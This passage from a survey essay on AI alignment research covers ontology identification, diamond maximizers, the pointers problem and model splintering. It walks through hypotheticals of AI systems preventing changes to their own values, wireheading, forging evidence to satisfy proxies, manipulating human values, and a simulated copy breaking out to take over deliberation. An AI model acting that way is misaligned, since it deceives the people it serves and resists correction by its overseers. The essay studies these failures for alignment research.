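### What unlimited computing power would settle

Soares and Fallenstein use an example from chess to defend studying computers too powerful to build. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but without the concept it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program. A working design for an unbounded diamond maximizer would similarly show what it takes for a goal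 to refer to something in the world, and would give engineers a standard for judging practical systems.

Arbital suggests starting with an agent that learns a simple causal network and has a goal concerning the cause of the cause of its observations. Researchers would then give it information that changes the network, and later place it in worlds that several networks describe equally well.

Researchers would also have to show that the agent has no motive to change what its goal refers to, the problem Armstrong studied in value learners. An agent that learned from labeled photographs might otherwise get people to label glass as diamond. Arbital proposes that the agent treat the boundaries of the category "diamond" as a historical fact that its future actions cannot change.

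Even a successful design would not run on any real computer, and its goal of making diamond would not specify what people value. It also would not settle how much an AI should care about chimpanzees, though it might show the AI how to recognize such borderline cases and ask about them. Arbital also suggests that some of this research may need to stay private, because a theory of multi-level maps would help people build powerful AI of any kind.

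MIRI soon restated parts of the problem for machine learning. Taylor and colleagues (2016) list eight research topics, including "generalizable environmental goals", which are goals about the state of the environment instead of sensory data. Another topic is how to make a system report cases that its training data does not settle.

By 2018 MIRI researchers were listing ontological crises among the problems of embedded agents, which are part of the world they model and much smaller than it. Such an agent cannot represent every possible world, so its hypotheses may not include the true one. It can still predict well. If it gives a hypothesis h a prior probability of π(h), its total log loss will exceed that of h by at most −log π(h), or about 6.9 for a prior of one in a thousand.

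An agent can make accurate predictions without accurately estimating latent variables, such as the amount of diamond in the world. AIXI-atomic, an extreme case, might correctly predict every image from its webcam and still be wrong about what each one shows.

### One problem or several

Pärnpuu argues that the term "ontology identification" covers several problems that differ greatly in difficulty. Many of them involve granularity, the level of detail at which a model describes things.

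The easiest cases are those in which a bridge law links a term in the old theory to a term in the new one, as when physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. For the diamond maximizer, a bridge law might read

x is a carbon atom ↔ x is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons.

With this law, a programmer can rewrite any goal about carbon atoms as a goal about nuclei. Pärnpuu thinks an agent can often find such laws by observing its environment.

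Bridge laws fail when one higher-level kind corresponds to many different lower-level arrangements, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Pain may take different physical forms in a human and a chimpanzee, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. An agent that knew of only one such combination would not notice the problem. Looking at the eyes can help the agent with eye color, but Pärnpuu warns that behavior is a less reliable guide to mental states.

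Incommensurability is the hardest case. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that a new general theory replaces the concepts of the old one instead of refining them. Newton's and Einstein's theories both explain the motions of the planets, but "mass" means something different in each. Since both theories fit much the same data, more data will not provide a translation between them. Pärnpuu thinks the agent would need to understand the theories themselves.

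Other cases depend on context. An AI that promotes economic growth in a city might learn astronomy and conclude that driving one person to work is worth almost nothing on a cosmic scale. A medical AI with a purely biological definition of "human" might harm patients who have many artificial parts. For changes of the first sort, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate its work under the old model and the new one, then keep whichever gives the higher rate of success. He acknowledges that this requires a measure of success that stays the same in both models, but an ontological crisis removes that measure.

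The classification usefully separates translations that facts alone can settle from those they can't. But it does not fully cover the diamond maximizer. The bridge law above counts carbon-14 as carbon, while a law requiring six neutrons would not, so even the easiest kind of case can involve a choice of values.

Pärnpuu pointed to the human brain as a system that handles ontology identification in many circumstances, an assumption Dai had disputed. He also thought neural networks might handle it implicitly, without any part that an observer could identify as the category "diamond".

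### Training an agent to want diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) described how fairly ordinary training might give a neural network a lasting interest in diamonds. He relied on shard theory, which holds that an agent's values are made up of many shards, separate influences on its decisions that are strengthened by rewards.

In Turner's story, a network first learns to predict a large body of data and to imitate people, some of whom are looking for diamonds. By then it should have a concept of diamond much like the human one. The trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a shiny white object that is not a diamond. Turner expects this training to produce something like the rule "if a diamond is nearby, approach it", because the network already has the concept of a diamond.

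Harder tasks follow, such as mazes and simulated chess, with a diamond at the end of each. The trainers also offer gambles. The network gets a penalty for taking two certain diamonds and a reward for taking a 50 percent chance of five, which teaches it to prefer the larger expected number. Eventually it understands its own training well enough to see that further changes could weaken its interest in diamonds, and it acts to prevent them. (It also kills everyone. Turner allows this because the story is only about whether training can instill a chosen goal.)

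In Turner's story, nobody defines diamond for the AI, which learns its own concept and steers toward typical examples. Turner would have been satisfied with an AI that made a great many diamonds and also wanted other things. He was not trying to build a maximizer, which he considered "anti-natural". This lowers the demands on the concept, because an agent that wants plenty of ordinary diamonds has less reason to look for unusual objects that barely qualify.

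Soares argued in an October 2022 reply that training only on diamonds would never teach the AI to think, and that harder tasks would reward it for other things, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Turner answered that his tasks did require thought, and that he did not mind if the AI had other values too.

Soares also expected the AI to become interested in whatever accompanied diamonds during training, such as glitter, a certain style of cut, or being close to a diamond. Turner agreed that this was one of his main worries, but thought relatively simple changes to the training would probably deal with it. One commenter raised the related problem that if the trainers sometimes mislabel objects, a network that has learned to predict the trainers' labels will collect more reward than one that has learned to recognize diamonds.

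Soares and Turner disagreed most sharply about reflection. Soares pointed out that when people think over their conflicting motives, the strongest one does not always win, so nobody could predict which of the AI's shards would survive. Turner replied that an AI that chose plans mainly by how many diamonds they would produce would reject any plan to stop caring about diamonds, since that plan would lead to fewer of them.

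This reply assumes that the AI can still tell what counts as a diamond. A change of ontology could alter its concept of a diamond without the AI deciding to change its values. Goertzel had feared the same thing for Friendliness in 2002. Turner listed the issue among his open questions, with the example of an AI that thinks it is a robot and then discovers that it is running on a server farm, which makes it unclear what being "near" a diamond means. Soares's reply did not discuss such cases and focused on whether the AI would come to care about diamonds at all.

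Soares objected that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had wanted to learn how to aim a mind reliably at a simple target, and Soares thought a method that happened to yield some diamond would not teach anyone how to do that. Turner answered that he had never claimed to solve the original problem, and that MIRI had been wrong to choose it. In his view, imagining unlimited computing power encourages researchers to think about agents that search every possible plan for the best one, a design he thought basically impossible to align.

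One advantage of Turner's proposal over Arbital's is that the programmers do not have to find the AI's concept of diamond, because training attaches the goal to it. But the proposal depends on what the AI learns early shaping what it learns later, and a commenter suspected that this effect might become very small in large networks. *Shard theory alignment requires magic* (2023) objected that the approach includes steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

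### Later proposals

The name "ontology identification" remained in use after MIRI's early work. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, whose main example also involves a diamond, uses the name for the obstacle that defeats its training strategies.

A later forum proposal would restrict the hypotheses an AI can use, as Arbital's causal models do. A simple program can describe patches of pixels shaped like dogs. The proposal assumes that a program with a very similar structure can describe the physical objects that cause those patches, so an AI limited to such programs would have a model in which dogs are easy to find. The proposal still needs an exact definition of "similar structure", and it seems better suited to dogs than to things like money or friendship, which have no characteristic shape.

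*Implications of automated ontology identification* asks what would follow if a machine could learn ontology identification from a limited set of examples. Suppose the examples are human answers to purely factual questions. If carrying a concept into a new ontology requires knowledge of human values, as the case of the chimpanzees suggests, then a successful machine must have obtained that knowledge from somewhere other than the answers. A reader suggested that it came from the assumption that a true boundary between the categories exists. That may be right, but in a borderline case such as the whale in the bay, it is unclear whether there is a true boundary.

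## The pointers problem: valuing things that exist only in a model

Programmers who cannot define what they want might still be able to point at it, by showing an AI examples or telling it to find out what people mean. Starting in 2017, Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a series of posts about keeping such a pointer aimed at the right thing. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* cites the first, "Stable Pointers to Value: An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function".

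In Demski's example, an AI tries to do whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation, as in coherent extrapolated volition. It cannot simulate this society, so it reasons about what the society would conclude. It infers that the society would build a simulation to understand the world it was making decisions about, and that the simulation would contain an exact copy of the AI. If the copy could break out, it could take over the deliberation and make the society want something easy, and the AI would still be following its goal as written.

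Demski calls ordinary wireheading the easy problem, because an AI that judges every plan by its current utility function has no reason to wirehead. The hard problem arises when the AI has to learn its goal from people, because it may be able to change what they want.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) considers goals about the physical world, such as building bridges. An AI that learned to recognize bridge-building from camera footage could satisfy its goal by playing itself a video of a bridge being built. In a better design, the AI learns a model of the world only by trying to predict well, and a separate classifier learns which states of that model count as building a bridge. Playing the video would then not satisfy the goal, because no bridge is being built in the model.

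Demski thought this design could also cope with an ontological crisis. When the AI adopts a new physics, it reinterprets the original examples in the new model and trains a new classifier on them. This AI still has the examples, whereas de Blanc's agent had only its old utility function to translate. But the examples only determine how to classify the cases they cover, so a classifier trained on cod and empty water could still classify whales either way.

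The design has a worse flaw, similar to one a commenter later raised about mislabeled objects in Turner's diamond training. The hypothesis "a scene that these people labeled as bridge-building" fits every label, so the correct idea of bridge-building can only tie with it, and only if nobody mislabels a scene. More examples do not help, because every new example also has a label. Demski suggested asking people to judge imaginary worlds in which someone builds a bridge and nobody labels anything, since the two hypotheses disagree there. But the AI would then have to describe the states of its model in terms people could understand.

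### Pointing to a flower

Wentworth began with a problem about a physical object that didn't involve values. *Pointing to a Flower* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a garden. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must then keep track of that flower as it moves, blooms and wilts.

Simple definitions of the flower fail. The program cannot follow the original molecules, because a living flower replaces most of them. It cannot look for things that resemble the flower, because the flower will change and its neighbors may look the same. If it follows a connected region of dense matter, it will lose track when someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water.

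Wentworth's answer uses information. Let X be everything inside a proposed boundary over the whole period, and let Y be everything far away. The noisy surroundings wipe out most of the detail in X before it reaches Y, so a summary f(X) contains everything about X that is relevant to Y:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

The right boundary is one that gives a smaller summary than any slightly different boundary would. If the boundary moves with the flower, the summary must include the flower's shape and color but not the arrangement of its cells, which hardly affects anything far away. If the boundary stays put while the flower moves out of it, the later flower counts as far away. Its cells are still arranged much as they were, so the summary must include that arrangement too.

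The definition does not mention atoms, so Wentworth argued that it would still work if someone switched the simulation from classical to quantum physics. This would improve on translating a goal state by state, at least for physical objects. He had not tried the definition on a simulated garden, and suggested a wave as an easier test, because a wave also moves while the material it is made of changes.

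The definition can give several answers. A petal has a good boundary of its own, and so does the flower minus one cell, so the program relies on the user's first outline to choose between them. Wentworth accepted that some puzzles, such as a ship rebuilt from another ship's planks, would have more than one answer, as they do for people. A commenter pointed out that words like "emotion", "grammar" and "cold" do not refer to objects with boundaries. This is a more serious limit, because much of what people care about has no such boundary either.

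### Values as functions of latent variables

Wentworth turned to values in November 2020 with *The Pointers Problem*. He took the name from Demski's posts, though he was not sure that he and Demski meant the same thing by it. His argument starts from the premise that people value the actual state of the world, not their own estimate of it.

To illustrate this, he imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world the same as a similar one without a genocide. The pictures of other worlds may show mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI could conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

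Some readers rejected the premise. One argued that he wanted his friends to be truly happy only because he would eventually discover if they weren't, and that would upset him. Wentworth gave a good counterexample in a later review of his own post. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a plaque and launched out of the solar system wants the name to be there, even though they will never find out whether it is. Wentworth wrote that he had reached the idea partly through economics, where incentives and bets fail if nobody can tell afterward what happened.

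The next premise is that the things people value are latent variables in their own models. For example, people see a smile and infer the happiness behind it. More data about molecules would not by itself help identify what people value, because they care about other people and trees, and had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

Wentworth's last premise is that these variables may not correspond to anything in the AI's model or in the world. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this wish. Wentworth concludes that unless someone can say what the variables refer to, talk of values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, like applying an operation to the wrong kind of data.

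He makes this precise with an idealized person who chooses the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(A = a)],

the expected utility of all the variables X in the person's model if the person sets their action A to a. The person never has to calculate u in full. If u is a sum with one term for each human being, and a decision affects only one of them, the person can compare the options by looking at that one term. This is how someone can value the happiness of people they will never think about.

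It also means that behavior reveals little about values. Let z stand for the latent variables and o for what the person observes. Averaging over z gives a new utility function,

u′(o, a) = Σ P(z | o, a) · u(z, o, a),

which leads to exactly the same choices as the old one. For example, a mother wants her son abroad to be happy, and gives a happy son a utility of 1 and an unhappy one 0. She thinks he is 90 percent likely to be happy if he writes a cheerful letter and 20 percent likely if he writes a gloomy one. An AI watching her cannot tell whether she values his happiness or gives cheerful letters a value of 0.9 and gloomy ones 0.2. If it settles on the letters, it can forge cheerful ones.

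Wentworth objects to an obvious remedy, in which the AI describes its possible actions and people rank those instead of pictures. He argues that people could not work out all the consequences, and that even if they could, their models might predict them badly. Some actions might not fit their models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's model.

The AI is therefore in the same position as the one serving the fishing village, which couldn't adopt the villagers' model but still needed it. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and saying what "correspond" means. He thought many latent variables did have such a correspondence. For example, even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, where examining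 one tree gives information about others. His hope that different minds converge on such patterns became the theory of natural abstractions.

### Kosoy's translation

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, restated the problem in a review of Wentworth's post. The user has a causal model and a utility function that depends on its unobserved variables. The AI has a different, better model, and someone has to translate the utility function from the user's model into the AI's. Kosoy thought this was important but not very new, because de Blanc had posed almost the same problem for a single agent changing its own ontology. Wentworth's post does not mention de Blanc, so the resemblance does not show that he drew on the earlier paper.

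Kosoy's main criticism was that Wentworth treats the user's model as fixed, although people learn. She proposed a construction that allows for learning:

1. The user has a loose basic model with a set of states S₀ and a reward r for each state. For each state and action, it allows a range of probabilities for what happens next, instead of specifying them exactly.
2. Each hypothesis h that the user might come to believe is a more detailed model, with its own states Sₕ and a translation map φₕ from Sₕ to S₀. Its predictions, once translated, must fall within the range that the basic model allows.
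3. The reward for a detailed state s is r(φₕ(s)).
4. The user starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis, and revises it in the light of experience.

The reward has the same form as de Blanc's U(φ(s)), but each hypothesis includes the map, so the user never has to construct one after a discovery. A person whose basic model includes "fish" can learn about cells, atoms and quantum fields without losing the goal. The drawback is that S₀ never changes. AIXI-atomic also has a fixed ontology, but Kosoy's basic model can consist of everyday things without specifying their physics.

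Kosoy would transfer the goal by giving the AI both the user's utility function and the user's prior. Demski had argued for including the prior. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the user does not trust that belief, the user has reason to distrust the AI's plans even if its utility function is perfect. An AI with the user's prior would trust any learning methods that the user would trust, so using that prior loses nothing. Demski admitted that using a human prior sounds like a terrible idea, given how irrational human beliefs can be. He meant the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which nobody yet knows how to extract.

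Kosoy argues that an AI with the user's goal and prior can still do better than the user because it has different sensors and different means of acting. These include a programmable computer, which in effect lets the AI consider more hypotheses than the user can.

The construction does not settle whether the whales in the bay count as fish. Two hypotheses could agree about every observation and differ only in that one maps whales to "fish" and the other to "no fish". If the basic model allows both, no evidence can favor one over the other. An agent whose prior gave the first hypothesis 70 percent and the second 30 percent would always value a whale at 0.7 of a fish. Kosoy acknowledged that it was an open question what an agent could learn when hypotheses are observationally indistinguishable. Her proposal moves the choice about whales into the user's prior, which is reasonable only if the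 user has a view on whether they count as fish.

### Having a concept, pointing to it and pursuing it

Some of the argument over Wentworth's post came from confusing three questions: whether the AI has a concept that matches the human one, how people can identify that concept, and how to make the AI act on it.

One commenter expected an advanced AI to understand English well enough for people to find the matching concept in its model by describing their own. Making the AI care about that concept would then be a separate "motivation problem". Another commenter doubted that shared words would guarantee a shared concept. For example, a person's concept of a fusion power generator may include safety features, while an AI's may cover only efficient fusion.

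Wentworth answered that even a perfect match would not be enough, because the people building the AI must be able to specify that match in a form training can use. Suppose they train an AI to maximize how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. Even if the AI knows exactly what the person wants, it has no reason to avoid harmful side effects that the person is unlikely to notice before pressing the button.

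The first commenter then imagined an alien who has talked with a human until they agree completely about what happiness is, but who does not care about human happiness. That seems a different difficulty from the one about ghosts. If some aliens obeyed any clear instruction while others needed rewards or brain surgery, a good pointer would be a sentence for one alien and a cluster of neurons for another. Wentworth replied that all these cases require specifying the right thing and ruling out easier substitutes. He called that step the pointers problem, and counted the existence of a matching concept as one part of it. Getting an AI to follow a correct specification was a further problem.

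Wentworth's division is useful, but the commenter was right that nobody can say whether a pointer is good enough without knowing what kind of system will use it.

A later commenter thought language models had settled the matter, since a person can ask a robot to pass the butter and it will pass the butter they meant. This is strong evidence that an AI can learn everyday human concepts, but weaker evidence that people can point it at those concepts, because a request works only if earlier training has made the AI act on what people mean. If that training rewarded whatever looked right to the trainers, it relied on their estimates, as the ranking of pictures did.

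### Depression and ancestors

In January 2021 Demski wrote a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, because readers were treating different issues as the main one. He separated five.

| Problem | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Amplified values | People cannot evaluate a whole world, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to do it better |
| Compressed pointers | Designers can give the AI only a little information, from which it must learn the rest |
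| Identifiability | Many combinations of values and beliefs fit the same behavior |
| Ontology mismatch | The AI's model may lack the variables that people value |
| Manipulation | The AI may make people's values easier to satisfy by changing them |

On identifiability, Demski cites Armstrong's result that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out badly wrong ones. For example, a person who competently seeks pleasure behaves just like one who seeks pain and always fails to get it. Demski thought Wentworth had mainly described ontology mismatch, along with some of the problem of amplified values.

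Demski's own example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Linking every pair of five symptoms takes ten connections, while linking each symptom to a single hidden cause takes only five. A mind may adopt the hidden cause for convenience and then come to care about it. An AI that could model all ten connections might have no variable for depression, yet people would still want it to cure depression.

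Wentworth's approach would look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubted that a good translation always exists, and preferred to start with what the person asking for help believes. The person can judge that the AI's estimate of depression tracks the truth without understanding the AI's model. People already defer this way to a psychiatrist with outstanding qualifications and a record of effective treatments, and may trust the psychiatrist more than themselves. The AI's estimate must agree with the true value of depression, as defined in the person's own model. If it only had to agree with the person's estimate, the AI could succeed by fooling the person.

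This improves on translation because it lets people accept a better theory of depression without first understanding it. It also relies heavily on their ability to tell a good psychiatrist from one who is merely persuasive.

Demski also revised the ghost example, because several readers had objected that if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to worry about their happiness. He imagined a society whose members explain honesty, diligence and even not murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that ghosts do not exist, they might keep these values without the explanation, drop them all, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway and which the belief had distorted. An AI could perhaps predict what they would do, but they might not trust their own reaction and might want help thinking it through.

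A commenter who favored shard theory replied that most of a person's values do not depend on a belief in ghosts, so those values would keep guiding behavior if that person stopped believing in them. This is probably true of ghosts, but it is less reassuring for concepts like "person" or "happiness", which a large share of human values involve.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (Jozdien, 2024) describes a milder version. An 18th-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat asks whether animals have souls. A helpful person could explain at length why souls are the wrong thing to ask about, or could answer yes or no to the question the altruist was trying to ask. The short answer requires a judgment about what role the idea of a soul played in the altruist's moral thinking.

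Demski suggested that an AI should treat all human feedback as only a proxy for what people want. He compared this to external reference semantics, Yudkowsky's approach in *Creating Friendly AI*, but did not think the earlier work contained enough to make the idea work.

### Preferences without a list of worlds

De Blanc and Wentworth both begin with a utility function over states or variables. Earlier in 2020, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) had argued that a rational agent does not need one. Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility, in which an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe and a computable function gives each configuration a number. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks.

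Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their axioms an agent has preferences about events, which are propositions such as "there is a fish in the bay". The agent can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", but it needs no list of complete worlds from which to build them. Tables and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. The value of an event E must agree with the values of its parts. For any other event A,

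U(E) = [U(E and A) · P(E and A) + U(E and not A) · P(E and not A)] / P(E).

This removes one source of ontological crises. A machine that values the event "the room is warm" can keep that event and add new propositions about quantum fields because, unlike de Blanc's temperature-keeping machine, it never had a complete description of the world to replace.

The axioms do not supply values for the new propositions. Suppose the machine in the bay gives "a finned animal is present" a value of 1, then learns that 10 percent of such animals are whales and the rest are fish. If it keeps that value, the formula requires 0.9 times the value of a fish plus 0.1 times the value of a whale to equal 1. The machine could coherently value both at 1, or value whales at 0 and fish at about 1.11. It could also coherently lower its value for finned animals to 0.9, with fish at 1 and whales at 0.

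Demski also wanted to allow preferences that no program could compute from a complete history of the world. In his example, an agent gets a utility of 10 for pushing a button on any day and −10 for never pushing it. A program reading an endless record of days without a push can never rule out a later push. An agent that values events needs only the probability of a push to calculate its expected utility. Suppose it gives a 1/4 chance to a push on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance of no push at all and an expected utility of 0. After three days without a push, the chance of one ever coming has fallen to 1/9, and the expected utility to about −7.8.

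Kosoy was unconvinced, and in a review she gave another version of the button example, in which a randomly chosen program runs and someone pushes the button if it halts. Anyone can simulate this process day by day, but no program can compute the probability of a push to arbitrary accuracy, so switching to events does not always help. She agreed that the ontology problem was real, but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker approach offered only a hint of a solution until someone explained what language the propositions are in and how their values change with evidence. She also thought the approach unnecessary, because her own theory handled changes of ontology while keeping a utility function. Demski later conceded that he had set up a false dichotomy by combining several separate points, and that most of the insights were Jeffrey's.

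In the discussion, one participant defended defining a utility function over everyday things and using physics only to describe in more detail how they behave. Demski doubted that people have one everyday ontology. Someone might draw some values from classical economics and others from a hippie view of life, and reconciling the two would take philosophical work that might never end. The reply was that human preferences are only partly coherent, so an AI should learn how they change instead of expecting principles of rationality to determine how they change. Demski's picture seems closer to how people think, but it gives an AI less guidance.

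Defining utility over events also does not preserve values that depend on a mistake. The formula divides by P(E), so once an agent is certain that ghosts do not exist, the value of "the ghosts are happy" is undefined. The axioms also apply to only one agent at a time. They allow the people of a fishing village to value fish without a theory of atoms, but an AI serving the village still has to find out which of its own propositions, if any, mean what the villagers mean by "there is a fish in the bay".

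## Model splintering: when one concept divides into several

In slides for a talk, *"Generalised" models*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia lasted, this person could be loyal to Croatia, communism and the federation without ranking them. Once the country broke up, the loyalties conflicted, and the person could not choose among them on the basis of earlier convictions, however strong.

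Armstrong had already ranked the possible results of an ontological crisis by how dangerous they were. In 2020 he named this kind of change model splintering. The old model treats several features as one concept because they have always occurred together. The new model includes cases where only some of them occur, so the concept can be extended in several conflicting ways.

### One imperfect model after another

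Many proposals in AI safety start from an ideal and approximate it. AIXI, for example, considers every computable environment, and a practical design might consider as many as its computer allows. Researchers who work this way ask how far the practical model is from the ideal one. Armstrong wanted them to study the step from one imperfect model to the next, which he thought they had neglected.

One of his reasons was that AIXI, the ideal agent, handles a change of physical theory like any other update. When it receives evidence for quantum mechanics, it shifts probability from programs that simulate classical physics to programs that simulate quantum physics. It does this with every observation, so its calculations don't show that this particular change might affect a goal.

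Another reason was that ethics has no ideal to approximate. Some philosophers hope to discover the true moral system and others hope to construct one, but neither group has one that a programmer could implement. People can still extend a rough moral rule to a new case, and Armstrong thought AI researchers could build on that ability.

The task is also smaller than finding a definition that works in every possible universe. A robot that sorts objects in a factory only needs a way to handle the odd objects it encounters, and people don't have to settle the ethics of a species bred to enjoy slavery if no one ever creates one. This argument works best for systems with limited capabilities, since a very capable AI could create new kinds of objects faster than people could judge them.

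### Models and refinements

Armstrong describes a model as M = {F, E, Q}.

- F is a set of features, such as the temperature of a room or whether an object is red.
- E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold.
- Q assigns probabilities. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment belongs to the set E₁, given that it belongs to E₂.

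E records the limits of each model. For Newton's mechanics, E would exclude speeds close to that of light. Armstrong wanted to avoid starting from a list of complete worlds, and noted that Demski had a similar aim in arguing for preferences about events.

A refinement is a new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} that covers everything the old one covered and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A projection q connects the two models by mapping some of the new environments, a set called E*₀, onto the old ones. Every old environment must have at least one new counterpart and may have many. To compare predictions, Armstrong translates the new probabilities into the old terms:

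Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new environments that q maps into E₁. The new model is a refinement if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q.

His example is the behavior of gases. The old model has four features (pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas) and uses the ideal gas law, which is the same for all gases. The new model adds a feature for the space the molecules themselves take up, and uses the van der Waals equation, which gives different results for different gases. Under ordinary conditions the difference is small. For one mole of gas at 300 kelvin in a 24.6-liter container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1 atmosphere, and the van der Waals equation gives a result within half a percent of that for both helium and carbon dioxide. In a one-liter container, the ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation gives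 about 25.2 for helium and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. The first container belongs to the old model's E, and q maps its helium and carbon dioxide versions to the same old environment by dropping the information about which gas it holds. The second container probably belongs only to the new model.

Like de Blanc's φ, the projection q maps from the new model to the old one. But φ had to match every new state with some mixture of old states, whereas q can leave new environments unmatched, so Armstrong's framework can represent situations the old model did not cover. It does not include a method for finding q, although finding such a map was de Blanc's main subject. In the gas example, q only has to drop a feature. Dropping features would not be enough for a machine whose new physics has no classical atoms, because its new model would not contain the old features.

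### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong used the blegg and rube factory from Yudkowsky's essays to show how refinement affects a goal. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark and contain palladium. Suppose an AI's reward R is the number of rubes, and its old model identifies them by color. Its new model also records texture, shape and whether an object glows.

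A refactoring of R is a reward function R* for the new model that agrees with the old one wherever the old one applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every environment e* in E*₀.

There are infinitely many refactorings. Let "red" equal 1 for a red object and 0 for any other, and do the same for "smooth", "cube" and "dark". Any mix

α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

gives an ordinary rube the value 1, since a rube has all four features, and an ordinary blegg the value 0, since it has none. The weights can even be negative. One of Armstrong's mixes is cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red, whose weights also sum to 1.

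| Object | Red only | Smooth only | Equal weights | Armstrong's mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

Armstrong points out that the minus sign on "red" is harmless as long as the features occur together. If the AI can see only that an object is red, it uses Q to infer that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, so it still expects a value of 1. The mistake matters when the features vary separately, and more so if the AI can vary them. An AI with Armstrong's mix could double the value of every rube by painting it blue.

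Adding features does not always cause trouble. Suppose the new model distinguishes red from reddish purple, and blue from bluish purple. If every rube is red or reddish purple and every blegg is blue or bluish purple, then all the refactorings still give the same result for every object the AI could encounter.

Disagreement between two refactorings is too broad a test for whether R splinters. In a factory with a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one new object, "count the red objects" and "count the red objects except the new one" both fit the past data perfectly, but they disagree even if the new object is an ordinary rube. By this test, a goal would splinter every time the factory made a rube.

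Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which approximately match R in familiar environments and can be defined simply using the new features. The refinement splinters R if two natural refactorings differ substantially. For the machine in the bay, classifying whales by appearance or by descent would both be natural, so its goal splinters. In a companion post, Armstrong also counts it as splintering when a refinement leaves no natural refactoring. Tegmark's AI would be an example, since its goal about souls has no obvious successor.

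### Looking back to the training data

An AI that checks only the latest change to its model can miss a splintering. Armstrong shows this with a training environment where every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg.

1. During training, the AI's model records only color, and its reward counts red objects.
2. The AI moves to a larger environment where color and shape vary independently. It still records only color, so "count the red objects" remains the natural reward.
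3. The AI begins to record shape. Its reward already concerns red objects in a place where some of them are eggs, so counting red objects is again the natural choice.

Neither change splinters the reward. But if the AI compares its final model directly with the training environment, it finds two natural readings of the reward, because "count the cubes" fits the training rewards equally well. The people who chose the rewards may have cared about shape. Armstrong concludes that the AI should compare each new model with the training environment rather than with the model just before it.

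De Blanc's agent could not do this, because it discards its old model once it has translated its goal. The example also qualifies Armstrong's own argument for studying one step at a time, since a goal can be translated acceptably at every step and still depend on an accidental feature of the first.

### Uses for a splintering test

Armstrong hoped that an AI able to detect splintering would know when to ask for help. Suppose the sorting AI learns to detect metals. In training, every rube contained palladium, but in the wider world many contain vanadium. The AI can then recognize that its training did not settle whether the metal matters, and ask a person. Human answers are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for such cases.

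A test of this kind could also indicate when to be cautious. Some designs for safer AI use a fixed level of caution. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best few percent of its options instead of taking the best one. Armstrong objected that no one knows how to set the percentage. He proposed that the AI act more conservatively the more its reward splinters.

Wireheading is another case. Suppose the AI's model has five features for the real properties of an object and five for what its detectors report about them. The two sets always matched in training, so the AI might have learned to value either. When it models a situation in which a detector is wrong, its reward splinters. Demski found the same ambiguity between "a bridge is being built" and "these people labeled this as bridge-building". Armstrong's test would at least expose the ambiguity, but the test has to be part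 of the AI's design, because an AI that already valued the detector reports would have no reason of its own to treat the choice between the two sets as open.

Armstrong also wanted to protect features that never vary in training. An AI that learned to distinguish happy humans from sad ones might replace them all with cheerful robots, because it had never seen an example in which being human made a difference. One remedy is to reward an environment e according to

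R(e) + α · log Q(e),

where α is a positive constant. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so environments that were very unlikely under the training model lose points. Armstrong thought this was almost certainly too strict. If the date is one of the features, for instance, everything that happens after training becomes suspect. Designers could exempt some features, but choosing them requires the judgment about what matters that the method was supposed to supply.

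He came to see most problems in AI safety as cases of splintering, and warned readers that "cure-alls cure nothing".

### Honor, gender and happiness

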